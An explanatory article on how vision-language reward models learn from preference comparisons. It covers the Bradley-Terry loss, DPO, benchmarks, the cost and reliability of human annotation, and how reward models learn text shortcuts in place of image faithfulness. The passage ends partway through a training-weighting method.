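# Limited human annotation for vision-language reward models and the use of automatic assessors

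## What is a reward model, and what does it learn from comparisons?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates which answers people would prefer. Developers train it on comparisons, each marking one of two answers as better. They then use its scores to train the model that writes the answers, or to filter that model's output. Developers worked out this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), on text-only chatbots. They now also use it for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) introduced an early example, LLaVA-RLHF.

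Having people compare answers about images is expensive, so developers have started using programs to label the answers instead. Whether this works depends on what a reward model learns from a label.

### Two captions of one photograph

A user asks a vision-language model to describe a photograph of two brown horses beside a red fence and receives two captions, "two brown horses beside a red fence" and "two brown horses beside a blue fence". The second contains a hallucination, a statement that the image does not support. The example comes from *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which creates the wrong caption by changing one colour word in the right one, so the two captions have the same length and differ only in a fact about the image.

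Someone who looks at the photograph and picks the red-fence caption produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt *x* (here the image and the request), a chosen response *y_w* and a rejected response *y_l*. The model that wrote the captions is called the policy. Developers collect these choices partly because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) points out.

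### From choices to scores

A choice is not yet a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published on paired comparisons in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score *r(x, y)*, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

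Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the red-fence caption a score of 3 and the blue-fence caption a score of 1. The difference is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that the red-fence caption will win about 88 of 100 comparisons. The other 12 might come from people who looked too quickly or had some other reason for their choice, and the formula does not distinguish between these cases.

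Training runs this in reverse. The labels are known and the scores are not, so developers adjust the model's weights until the observed choices become as probable as possible. For each pair they minimise the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

and average it over the dataset. The loss is small when the chosen response already scores well above the rejected one, and it grows when the order is wrong.

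| Red-fence score minus blue-fence score | Predicted chance that red wins | Loss if the label favours red | Loss if the label favours blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.13 |

The formula also determines the size of each correction, which equals the probability the model gave to the option that was not chosen. With a difference of 2 and a label for red, the correction is 0.12. With a difference of −2 and the same label, it is 0.88, so the pairs the model gets badly wrong change its weights most.

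Training adjusts the reward model's weights to separate chosen responses from rejected ones, but the label doesn't include the reason for the choice. In the horse pair, the colour of the fence is the only difference the model can learn. Two answers from different writers usually differ in length, tone and amount of detail as well as in accuracy. Li and colleagues argue that the reward model learns all of these differences, so they edit a single fact inside an existing caption.

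The Bradley-Terry model makes a fairly strong assumption about people's preferences. It gives each response one score, so score differences add up. If caption A scores 2 above B and B scores 1 above C, then A must score 3 above C and be preferred about 95% of the time. The model therefore can't fit circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out that the model also gives only the probability of a preference, not its strength. A minor error that every annotator notices can therefore produce a wider score gap than a serious error that half of them miss.

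### Only differences within a prompt count

If the two captions had scores of 103 and 101 instead of 3 and 1, the difference would still be 2, so the predicted chance would still be 88% and the loss would not change. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount *f(x)* that depends only on the prompt, and state that equivalent functions imply the same preferences. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore cannot distinguish equivalent functions, however many are collected.

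A score therefore means little on its own. If the red-fence caption gets 3 and an answer about a bar chart gets 5, the second answer is not necessarily better. The same network scores both, so the numbers are not arbitrary, but the training data included no comparisons between answers to different prompts. Some developers shift the scores so that they average zero, which is tidier but adds no information about how scores compare across prompts.

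### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model, often called "discriminative" in papers, outputs one number per response. Wang, Chris and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-VL Reward*, built theirs from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters. In the original model, a visual encoder turns the image into features, an adapter converts these into tokens that the language model can process alongside the words, and a last layer predicts the next word. The team replaced that last layer with a reward head, which computes a single score from the model's internal state after the final token of the answer. They then trained the model with the loss above. In the conventional design, each candidate needs its own pass through the network, so comparing sixteen captions takes sixteen passes (*You Only Judge Once*, 2026).

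A generative reward model writes its verdict as text. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic version, in which the model receives an instruction, the image, the question and both responses, then outputs a token, A or B. Training raises the probability of the token that matches the label. In newer versions, the model first writes its reasoning, and developers train it by reinforcement learning, with one point for a verdict that agrees with the label and one for following the required format. These versions do not use the Bradley-Terry formula, but they still rely on the label to define the correct verdict.

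A scalar model scores each response alone, so the order of the captions cannot affect the result. A generative model that reads both captions at once may favour whichever comes first, so careful evaluators run it in both orders. Its verdict can also change between runs because its text is sampled randomly, whereas *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) shows a scalar model returning the same number a hundred times. However, a person can check a written verdict such as "The fence is red, and caption B calls it blue" against the photograph, which isn't possible with a score of 1.

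Some reward models write a critique of a response before scoring it. The one trained in *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) computes the score from both the response and the critique. The annotators had explained their rankings only briefly, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to expand the explanations into fuller text for training.

### What developers do with the reward

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If two of sixteen captions of the horse photograph correctly call the fence red, a good reward model will give one of them the highest score, but it can't supply a correct caption if all sixteen call the fence blue.

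Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

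Here KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy can drift away from such responses or collapse into a few high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model in the training loop. Its starting point is that the best policy under the objective above has a known form, from which the reward can be recovered:

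$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The term *Z(x)* is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both captions and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The remaining score is made of the policy's own probabilities and goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss. Training makes the red-fence caption more likely, relative to the reference policy, than the blue-fence one.

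DPO still needs labelled pairs, and the labels often come from a reward model that was itself trained on labels. The policy writes several responses, the reward model or another automatic assessor (any program that labels responses in place of a person) marks the better and the worse, and DPO trains the policy on the result. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe reward models in this role as a cheaper and more scalable alternative to manual annotation.

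### Pairwise accuracy and three benchmarks

Reward models are usually tested on pairwise accuracy, which is how often the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one in pairs that have trusted labels and were not in its training data. Random guessing gets about 50%. A correct ranking counts the same whether the two scores differ by 0.01 or by 5. Work on vision-language reward models relies mainly on three benchmarks.

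The released version of VL-RewardBench has 1,247 pairs, with 181 on general requests, 749 on hallucination and 317 on reasoning. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for hard cases in seven existing datasets. For general requests and hallucination, they had four small vision-language models judge each candidate pair and kept the pairs that all four got wrong. For reasoning, commercial models wrote the answers and GPT-4o drafted the labels. Human annotators then checked the labels in all three groups. Because the filter kept only pairs that the four small models misjudged, a model that resembles those four can score below 50%. Since hallucination makes up three fifths of the pairs, researchers report both the overall accuracy and the macro average, the mean of the accuracies on the three groups.

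*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is larger and broader, with 5,211 pairs on general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. The public release has 4,711 because the licence of one source, a collection of hateful memes, did not allow its inclusion. The release therefore has no test of toxicity, and social bias is its only safety topic. For long answers in most areas, the correct choice was decided by a majority vote of three expert annotators. For short answers and code, it came from the correct answers in the source data. The horse captions would fit under general correctness, where one response is right and the other wrong. General preference covers pairs in which both responses are right, or both are wrong, but people still prefer one.

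MM-RLHF-RewardBench is the smallest benchmark, with 170 pairs. Zhang and colleagues built it by sampling ten examples from each category of their MM-RLHF dataset, which covers images, video and safety. People had ranked several responses to each example, and the pairs come from those rankings. Besides ordinary accuracy, the team defined a stricter measure called ACC+, which is the share of examples in which the model orders every pair correctly. If a model orders two of an example's three pairs correctly, those two pairs raise its accuracy, but the example doesn't count toward ACC+.

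Benchmarks with more pairs measure accuracy more precisely. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points on 170 independent pairs, 1.3 on 1,247 and 0.7 on 4,711. The 170 pairs are not fully independent, since several share a prompt, so a gap of two or three points on that benchmark is very weak evidence of a real difference.

### Where the labels come from

Rafailov and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry loss on the assumption that the comparisons are a sample of human preferences. The loss uses a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, but no information about who made the choice, so it cannot be used to check that assumption. In the loss for Skywork-VL Reward, Wang and colleagues define the preferred response as "the one chosen by the annotator or judge", where a judge is a general model that developers prompt to evaluate answers. They used the same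 loss for GPT-4o's judgments on images and some 50,000 comparisons by human annotators on reasoning problems.

Suppose a program wrongly marks the blue-fence caption as the better one for the horse photograph. A reward model that had correctly scored the red-fence caption 2 points higher now has a loss of 2.13 instead of 0.13, and training pushes the two scores towards each other, with a gradient of magnitude 0.88 on each. A careful person's label would produce the same gradient in a model that was wrong by 2 points, because the loss treats every label as evidence of what people prefer, whether a person or a program supplied it.

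## Why are human comparisons scarce for vision-language models?

Choosing between the two horse captions takes a few seconds, because they are short and differ in one word. Most answers in real training data are longer and differ in many places, and a person has to check those differences against the image before choosing.

### What an annotator does for one pair

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* includes a typical case in which a user asks where a photograph of the inside of an airport was taken. One version of the model answers in one sentence that this is the Houston airport. A later version, trained with RLHF, answers in three sentences. It describes the scene as a baggage claim area and also as the lobby of the George Bush Intercontinental Airport, and adds that a large sign gives the airport's name and location and that people, handbags and suitcases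 confirm the setting.

An annotator comparing the two answers has to check one claim in the short answer and about ten in the long one, each against the photograph. This includes checking whether there are suitcases and whether the place is a baggage hall or a lobby. The researchers' reference answer quotes the sign as "Welcome to Houston, Texas", which gives the city but not the airport, and Houston has more than one. Unless something else in the picture identifies the airport, its name is a guess, and checking it may take a web search.

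The annotator then has to weigh errors against helpfulness. The long answer is more useful to someone who wants to know the exact place, if the name is right. The LLaVA-RLHF team had workers choose the response with fewer hallucinations, and use helpfulness only to break ties. Under that rule, the short answer wins if the airport name is unsupported. Yet the researchers present the long answer as an example of how RLHF made the model more helpful, so even people who know the rule could reasonably disagree about this pair.

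Some projects require annotators to do much more than choose the better answer. For MM-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues had annotators score every answer on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical considerations, explain their scores in writing, and then rank all the answers to a question. If all the answers were equally poor, the annotator wrote a correct one, and if they were equally good, the annotator added deliberate errors to a copy to create a worse one. Each question in the "long" group of image tasks took more than eight minutes on average, although "long" meant only that GPT-4o's answer exceeded 128 characters, or about two sentences. At eight minutes each, the 9,575 questions in that group would take about 1,280 hours.

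Ranking spreads the annotation time over several pairs, since four ranked answers yield six comparisons. MM-RLHF has about 30,000 questions and 120,000 pairs, or four pairs per question, so a long question takes roughly two minutes per pair. However, the four pairs share an image and often the same mistakes, so they give a reward model less new information than four unrelated pairs would.

### Experts and disagreement

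Besides taking time, comparing answers sometimes requires expertise that most annotators lack. The benchmark Multimodal RewardBench includes mathematics problems and college exam questions in 30 subjects, from the humanities to medicine. Yasunaga and colleagues recruited specialists for each subject through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and offered $250 an hour.

These questions come with answer keys, but experts are still needed because a key can't show whether the reasoning behind a correct answer is sound. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question from one model and picked one with the correct result and one with an incorrect result. They dropped a fifth of the questions because all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. Experts then read the reasoning in the correct answers and found flaws in about 40% of them, which the team also discarded. Using the answer key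 alone would have put faulty reasoning in the "chosen" position in about two of every five pairs. Many of those pairs would still have been in the right order, since a correct answer with flawed reasoning can be better than a wrong answer, but a reward model trained on them would learn to reward the flawed reasoning.

With three experts to an answer and 40% of the answers rejected, each pair that survived took an average of five expert judgments.

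Captions and general requests have no answer key, so three annotators each made three judgments: whether the first answer was correct, whether the second was correct, and which was better, with ties allowed. The team discarded a pair if the annotators gave three different verdicts on the comparison or if the majority called it a tie. This makes the benchmark cleaner but removes close cases, which a reward model will still have to score in use.

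In the early pilots, all three annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time. Some of them objected to details that could not be verified from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Yasunaga and colleagues rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors, including major omissions, so that "this is a photo of a person" would fail as a detailed caption. Unanimous agreement on correctness rose to 75%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

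A simple model shows what these rates mean for a single label. Suppose each annotator gives a wrong yes-or-no verdict with probability *q*, independently of the others. All three then agree with probability

$$(1-q)^3 + q^3 = 1 - 3q(1-q)$$

Agreement of 61% corresponds to a single-annotator error rate *q* of about 15%, and agreement of 75%, under the better instructions, to about 9%. A majority of three is wrong with probability 3*q*²(1−*q*) + *q*³, which is about 6% in the first case and 2% in the second. At the 9% rate, using three annotators instead of one triples the cost and removes most of the errors. The 2% is optimistic, because a blurred image or a misleading question can lead several annotators to make the same mistake.

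Part of the gain in agreement also came from changing what annotators were asked. Annotators who ignore minor flaws agree more often, but their labels contain less information about those flaws. A developer who wants a reward model to detect small visual errors needs the more detailed instructions, and will probably have to accept more disagreement or pay for more votes.

### How many human labels exist

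The price of a human comparison depends on the work involved. The 10,000 crowdworker preferences collected for LLaVA-RLHF cost $3,000, or 30 cents each. If three experts each spent eight minutes on an answer at $250 an hour, one label would cost $100. Everyday images don't warrant that much expert time, so the price of labelling them is a poor guide to the cost of labelling answers on medicine or geometry.

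The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) lists the sizes of the main human-labelled image datasets. They include LLaVA-RLHF and MM-RLHF, as well as RLHF-V, for which people corrected a model's answers, and M-HalDetect, for which they marked hallucinations clause by clause. Among text datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains conversations in which people chose between two replies. Wu (2026) gives its size in *Aligning to Illusions*. HelpSteer3 adds written human feedback to each comparison. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) used it in *GRAM-R²* alongside a much larger pool they assembled from six open datasets.

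| Dataset | Input | Examples | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | Images | 1,400 | People correcting answers |
| LLaVA-RLHF | Images | 10,000 | Crowdworkers |
| M-HalDetect | Images | 16,000 | People marking hallucinated clauses |
| MM-RLHF | Images and video | 120,000 | More than 50 annotators and 8 experts, over two months |
| HelpSteer3 | Text | 40,500 | People, with written feedback |
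| HH-RLHF | Text | 169,352 | People |
| GRAM-R² pool | Text | About 1,000,000 | People and models |

In early 2025, Zhang and colleagues found few human-labelled datasets for vision-language models, most with fewer than 10,000 examples. The three smallest are now mainly of historical interest because they contain answers from early models such as LLaVA and InstructBLIP.

More recently, in *MSRL*, Wang and colleagues called the scarcity "profound" and the cost of labelling massive new datasets prohibitive. They trained a reward model on 400,000 text comparisons from the GRAM-R² pool and then on 20,000 multimodal ones. This twenty-to-one ratio overstates the shortage of human labels, because the text pool includes machine labels and the 20,000 multimodal comparisons were a random sample from larger sources. The largest purely human collections in the table are much closer in size, with 120,000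 multimodal pairs in MM-RLHF and 169,000 text pairs in HH-RLHF.

But the 120,000 pairs in MM-RLHF have to cover a much wider range of material, including photographs, charts, mathematics, medical images, text in images, video and safety. They come from about 30,000 questions, of which only 4,235 are about video and 1,999 about safety. A developer who needs labels for one kind of task, such as reading engineering drawings, may find a few dozen relevant questions or none. Public human data for vision-language models consists of one fairly large general dataset and several small ones.

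### Why labels age

A correct label, such as the preference for the red-fence caption, stays correct, but it can become less useful as the policy changes. The reward model has to score the policy's current answers, which may contain mistakes that the old pairs did not include.

This can happen within a single training run. For LLaVA-RLHF, annotators compared answers that the researchers had sampled from the model before reinforcement learning changed it. The researchers observed that models trained with RLHF often write longer answers, and that longer answers from vision-language models tend to contain more hallucinations. In preliminary experiments, their reward model sometimes failed to detect the hallucinations in the new answers. The two airport answers show how this problem can arise. The earlier model left out the airport's name, and the later one gave it with too little evidence. A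 reward model trained mostly on comparisons of short answers has had few examples of invented details to learn from.

The researchers instead blamed these failures on the weak connection between vision and language in the model underlying their reward model, and saw no guarantee that more labels would help. Earlier work on text had dealt with the problem by collecting new human comparisons after each round of training. The LLaVA-RLHF team considered this too expensive and gave the reward model image captions to check against instead. Their experience fits the idea that labels become outdated as the policy changes, but it can't separate that effect from the reward model's weak grasp of images. A cleaner test would train two reward models on the same number of labels, one with old answers and one with new, and compare them on the current policy.

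The drift is larger over several years. The image answers in MM-RLHF came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-OV-72B, all released in 2024. A policy trained in 2026 probably makes fewer of their obvious mistakes. Pairs decided by such mistakes can still teach a reward model the basics, but it soon ranks them correctly and then learns little more from them.

Annotation standards also change. After Yasunaga and colleagues revised their instructions, a vague caption counted as wrong, though an annotator might have accepted it before. Labels made before and after such a revision follow slightly different standards, so mixing them adds contradictions to the training data.

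### Do user votes solve the problem?

User-voting platforms avoid much of the expense because they don't pay for votes. On a site such as WildVision, a visitor uploads an image, asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The models can be current, and the questions come from people who want an answer. With enough visitors, a platform can collect more comparisons than most research teams could afford. This is a good argument that human preferences about images are not scarce in general.

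A vote records which answer the visitor preferred. Sometimes the visitor is the best judge, for example when the photograph shows their own kitchen, but someone who uploads a chart because they need help reading it can't easily check what a model says about it. Visitors also don't have to check every claim in an answer, so one that invents a plausible airport name could easily win. Usually only one person votes on each pair, so there is no majority to correct a careless choice.

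Votes are therefore strong evidence of what users prefer, but they don't reliably show whether an answer matches the image. A developer can filter the votes or pay someone to recheck a sample, but rechecking brings back the cost that the votes saved.

### Rankings that a reward model fills in first

Companies that train large models can collect their own labels continuously. According to its *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), ByteDance Seed samples answers from its best current in-house models, which helps keep the comparisons up to date. The team removes answers that are too similar or differ too much in length. Annotators compare the remaining answers on a five-point scale, highlight problems such as hallucinations and explain them in detail. They also pick the answer that would need the least editing to correct or improve. The team updates both the guidelines and the training data as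 standards change.

Asking annotators which answer needs the least editing is a sensible addition. A long answer with one wrong word may be more valuable than a short, vague answer with no errors, and asking about editing captures this better than asking which answer is "better". *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* reports that, for Llama 3.1, Meta also let annotators edit the chosen answers, in addition to collecting ratings on a seven-point scale.

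ByteDance Seed also has its latest reward model fill in a ranking before the annotator starts. The annotator then checks and corrects that ranking instead of building one from scratch. ByteDance Seed reports that this makes the work faster and the evaluations "more consistent and objective". Zhang and colleagues proposed a similar division of labour to reduce annotation costs.

Consistency is weak evidence here, because annotators who accept the suggested ranking will also agree with one another. Suppose the reward model orders 20% of pairs wrongly, and each annotator notices half of those errors and adds none. One annotator leaves 10% of the labels wrong, and so does a majority vote of three, because there is an even chance that at least two of them will miss any given bad suggestion. In the earlier calculation, with independent mistakes, a majority vote cut the error rate from 9% to 2%.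 That benefit disappears here because all three annotators start from the same suggestion.

Wu ran an experiment that bears on how often people fail to notice a wrong verdict, though it tested text, not images. It builds on psychological research on "choice blindness", in which people chose between photographs of faces, and most failed to notice when the experimenter handed them the photograph they had rejected.

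Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and asked each of them to choose the better chatbot reply in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. On some trials, they then had to justify their choice on a new page, which showed a single reply labeled as their choice. For four of each person's 20 pairs, the page showed the reply they had rejected.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants objected to none of their four. One participant had chosen a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by connecting the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which states that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

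Not all of the 91% who raised no objection were fooled. Wu used language models, with a manual check, to work out which of the two replies each justification fitted. In 34.5% of the swaps, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered it without noticing that the text had changed. In 21% they defended the reply they had rejected, and in 35.5% they wrote something too vague to assign to either, such as "Good response. I like it". Some participants who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Objections are what matter for a dataset, and the experiment measures how rarely people object to a swap more precisely than how rarely they notice one.

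The swap also came after the choice, so the original selections could still have been sound. However, participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, little better than chance, which is some separate evidence that their selections were unreliable. Many of the pairs may simply have been close, and a suggestion is likely to have the most influence on close pairs.

Errors should be easier to catch for an annotator at ByteDance than for Wu's participants. The annotator sees the suggested ranking before judging, isn't told that the ranking is their own, and can compare the answers, whereas Wu's participants saw only one reply on the justification page. But long answers about an image take more effort to check than two short replies, and a tired annotator may accept a plausible ranking to avoid that effort. The experiment can't be used to estimate an error rate for pre-filled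 rankings, but it does weaken the case for the common safeguard of asking annotators to explain their verdicts. In a fifth of the swaps, participants explained a choice they had never made, so a written explanation is poor evidence that an annotator reached the verdict independently.

Developers could measure the effect by reversing a small random share of the pre-filled rankings and counting how many the annotators correct. They could also leave some rankings blank and compare the results with the pre-filled ones. Both checks would take up some of the time that pre-filling saves, but without them a developer cannot tell how much of a "human" label came from the reward model.

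## What does a reward model miss when its labels are few or narrow?

A reward model can be wrong even if every label it was trained on is correct. When there are few labels, chance has a large influence on which scores fit them best. Labelled pairs that all differ in the same way give no information about other differences between answers, however many pairs there are.

### How fast error falls with more labels

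Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, calculate how quickly the influence of chance shrinks. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features of the prompt and answer. For a language model, those features would be the internal state just before the last layer, and training would fit only the *d* weights. They also assume that the features and weights are bounded, and that annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Annotators can therefore make random errors, but they have no bias of their own, such as a preference for long answers that isn't part of the true reward.

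Let θ* be the true weights and θ̂ the weights that best fit *n* labels. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^{*}\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *C* grows with the range of possible scores. With a few hundred features or more, the logarithm hardly matters, and the error falls roughly as the square root of *d/n*. Halving it takes four times as many labels, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. At the 30 cents per label that the LLaVA-RLHF team paid, going from 10,000 labels to 40,000 would cost another $9,000 and remove half of this error.

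Most reward models don't satisfy the formula's assumption of fixed features, because training also changes the network that computes them. The formula therefore can't predict their error, though the square root is still a reasonable first guess at how slowly the error falls with more labels.

### Differences that no pair contains

The subscript Σ in the formula stands for an important restriction. For any error *u* in the weights,

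$$\|u\|_{\Sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u\cdot\Delta_i)^2$$

where Δ*ᵢ* is the difference between the features of the two answers in pair *i*. An error counts only if it changes the score difference in some labelled pair. If it changes none of them, it adds nothing to the sum, and the bound places no limit on its size.

Suppose that, for questions about the colour of the fence in the horse photograph, the chosen answer is always a plain "red", while the rejected one is wrong and adds a detail, as in "blue, with a farmer leaning on it". One feature records whether the photograph supports the colour, and another records whether the answer is free of added detail. Both features are 1 higher for the chosen answer in every pair, so the labels determine only the sum of their weights. A model with a weight of 2 on the first feature and 0 on the second predicts that the chosen answer will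 win 88% of the time, and so does a model with those weights swapped.

The two models disagree when "red, with two horses beside it" is paired with a plain "blue". The first model gives the correct answer an 88% chance of winning, and the second gives it 12%. A few dozen pairs of this new kind would show which model is right, which even ten million more of the original kind would not do.

Zhu and colleagues prove that poor coverage can reduce reward however many comparisons are collected. In their example, which has four possible answers, picking the answer with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 of reward on average. They propose lowering the scores of answers that the data cover poorly, and they argue that a penalty for drifting from the reference policy works similarly. This makes the policy more cautious but adds no information about those answers to the reward model.

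Li and colleagues, who supplied the horse example, ran an experiment that nearly meets the theory's assumptions. They froze a two-billion-parameter vision-language model and trained only a linear layer of 2,048 weights on top of its features. Each training pair was a caption and an edited copy of it. They ranked the pairs by how much the edit changed the score from CLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches an image. They trained one layer on 15,000 pairs from the top of the ranking and another on 15,000 from the bottom.

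The two reward models scored almost the same on the five main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, the second model did better on the hallucination pairs (78.4% against 72.0%) and the first did better on the reasoning pairs (63.4% against 56.8%). The hallucination gap is about three standard errors and the reasoning gap is less than two, so the evidence for the hallucination gap is much stronger. In the same series of experiments, training on four times as many pairs changed benchmark accuracy by at most 1.4 points, so with these fixed features the kind of pair mattered more than the number of pairs.

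### Three datasets, tested on one another

Developers rarely know which differences their pairs leave out. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, looked for the gaps by training reward models on one dataset and testing them on others. They used three datasets that all aim at faithful, helpful answers about images:

- VLFeedback has about 79,000 training questions with four answers each, which OpenAI's GPT-4V compared.
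- POVID has about 16,000, each with a correct answer and a copy into which GPT-4V inserted hallucinations.
- RLHF-V, in a larger version than the one in the earlier table, has about 5,300, each with a model's answer and a person's correction of it.

The researchers trained one scalar reward model per dataset, each starting from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model with eight billion parameters. The training and test parts of each dataset shared no images. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

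| Training data | Test on VLFeedback | Test on POVID | Test on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Average accuracy was 91.4% on data like the training set and 68.1% on the other datasets. The reward model trained on POVID made no mistakes on POVID test pairs but did slightly worse than chance on RLHF-V. Part of the drop may come from the labels, since GPT-4V and human correctors probably disagree about some pairs, and no reward model could match both on those pairs.

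The team next trained and tested reward models without images. These models lost an average of only 1.2 points on familiar data. Reward models trained with images lost 2.8 points when the team withheld the images at test time, so most of what they had learned was about the text.

A reward model should be able to judge some pairs without the image, as a careful person could if one answer contradicted itself or ignored the question. But the text-only models did much worse on the other datasets, so many of the patterns they had learned were shortcuts, features that predict the labels in one dataset without making an answer better.

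The researchers devised a measure called shortcut-failure degradation to find out how far the ordinary reward models relied on the same shortcuts. They ran the text-only model on an unfamiliar test set and split the set into the pairs it ordered correctly and the pairs it got wrong. The measure is the accuracy of the ordinary model, which sees the images, on the first group minus its accuracy on the second. It would be close to zero if the two models made unrelated mistakes. Across the six combinations of training and test data, it ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

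The measure probably overstates the reliance on text. The two models share their starting weights and training pairs, so they would tend to fail on the same difficult pairs anyway, and a pair with a wrong label is likely to be marked as an error for both. But difficulty alone can't easily explain a gap of 40 points when withholding the images reduces performance so little.

Dataset size had little effect on how well the reward model transferred. Trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback questions, it averaged 78.8% accuracy on the other two datasets, and trained on all 79,000 it averaged 79.3%. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so 26 times as many should cut it to about a fifth. Since accuracy barely changed, sampling error can't have caused much of the remaining 21% error. The smallest VLFeedback sample also transferred better than all of RLHF-V (71.3%) or POVID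 (53.9%). That comparison is a little unfair, because each VLFeedback question has four answers, which make up to six pairs, so 3,000 questions can supply up to 18,000 comparisons. The researchers also didn't test samples of a few hundred questions, where size may well matter.

Li and colleagues argue that a reward model makes little use of the image because text features are easier to learn, since an image holds far more fine detail than a short answer. When they let the reward model process each image in more pieces, accuracy on unfamiliar data rose for the POVID and RLHF-V models, but going from six pieces to twelve barely reduced the reliance on shortcuts. Where the reward head takes its input may also matter. A standard reward head uses the last layer, but *MJ1* (2026) cites evidence that visual information largely stops spreading well before a model's final layers.

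### How POVID gives away the wrong answer

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, built POVID to avoid pairs in which both answers are wrong. They took about 17,000 answers from an existing dataset, treated them as correct, and had GPT-4V write a flawed version of each. For captions, GPT-4V added objects that often occur alongside those pictured, or changed attributes and relationships. For example, one original caption describes two men in a small boat, one of them watching television, and GPT-4V's version gives them fishing poles.

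Another question is whether a person is standing next to water. The original answer is yes and mentions a sunset and a lake. The rewritten answer is no, describes a man on an ice field, and adds a few buildings in the distance.

The text-only reward model picked out the flawed answer in 99.5% of the test pairs, even though these are factual errors and the natural way to find them is to look at the pictures. Li and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4V's tendency, when inserting errors, to add description that the question didn't ask for, like those distant buildings, which the reward model learns to mark down. When the researchers slightly reworded both answers in one pair, neither the text-only model nor the ordinary one scored the correct answer higher. The second fence model failed in the same way, by penalising added detail and ignoring the colour.

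One reworded pair is not enough to establish exactly which cue the models used. Length is an obvious candidate, since the chosen answer is longer in only 31.5% of POVID pairs, so always picking the shorter answer would be right about two thirds of the time. But accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers balanced the lengths, so the text-only model must have used other cues, perhaps including GPT-4V's habits of phrasing. Length may still have hurt the POVID model on RLHF-V, where the chosen answer is longer in 67.8% of pairs and a preference for short answers would usually be wrong.

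POVID works much better for its original purpose, which was to train a policy directly with DPO. When Zhou and colleagues trained a policy on the rewritten answers, the share of the policy's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 66.8% to 39.6%. Making typical hallucinations less likely helps a policy, even if the same pairs don't teach a reward model to check an answer against the image.

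### Giving more weight to pairs that text cannot decide

Li and colleagues considered it impractical to remove every shortcut from the data, since many are invisible even to people. They changed the training instead. They start with two identical copies of the reward model and give both the same pairs, but only the main copy receives the images. For each pair, they compute the ordinary loss of the main copy, *L*, and of the text-only copy, *L_t*, and combine them into a weight:

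$$w = \frac{L_t}{L + L_t}$$

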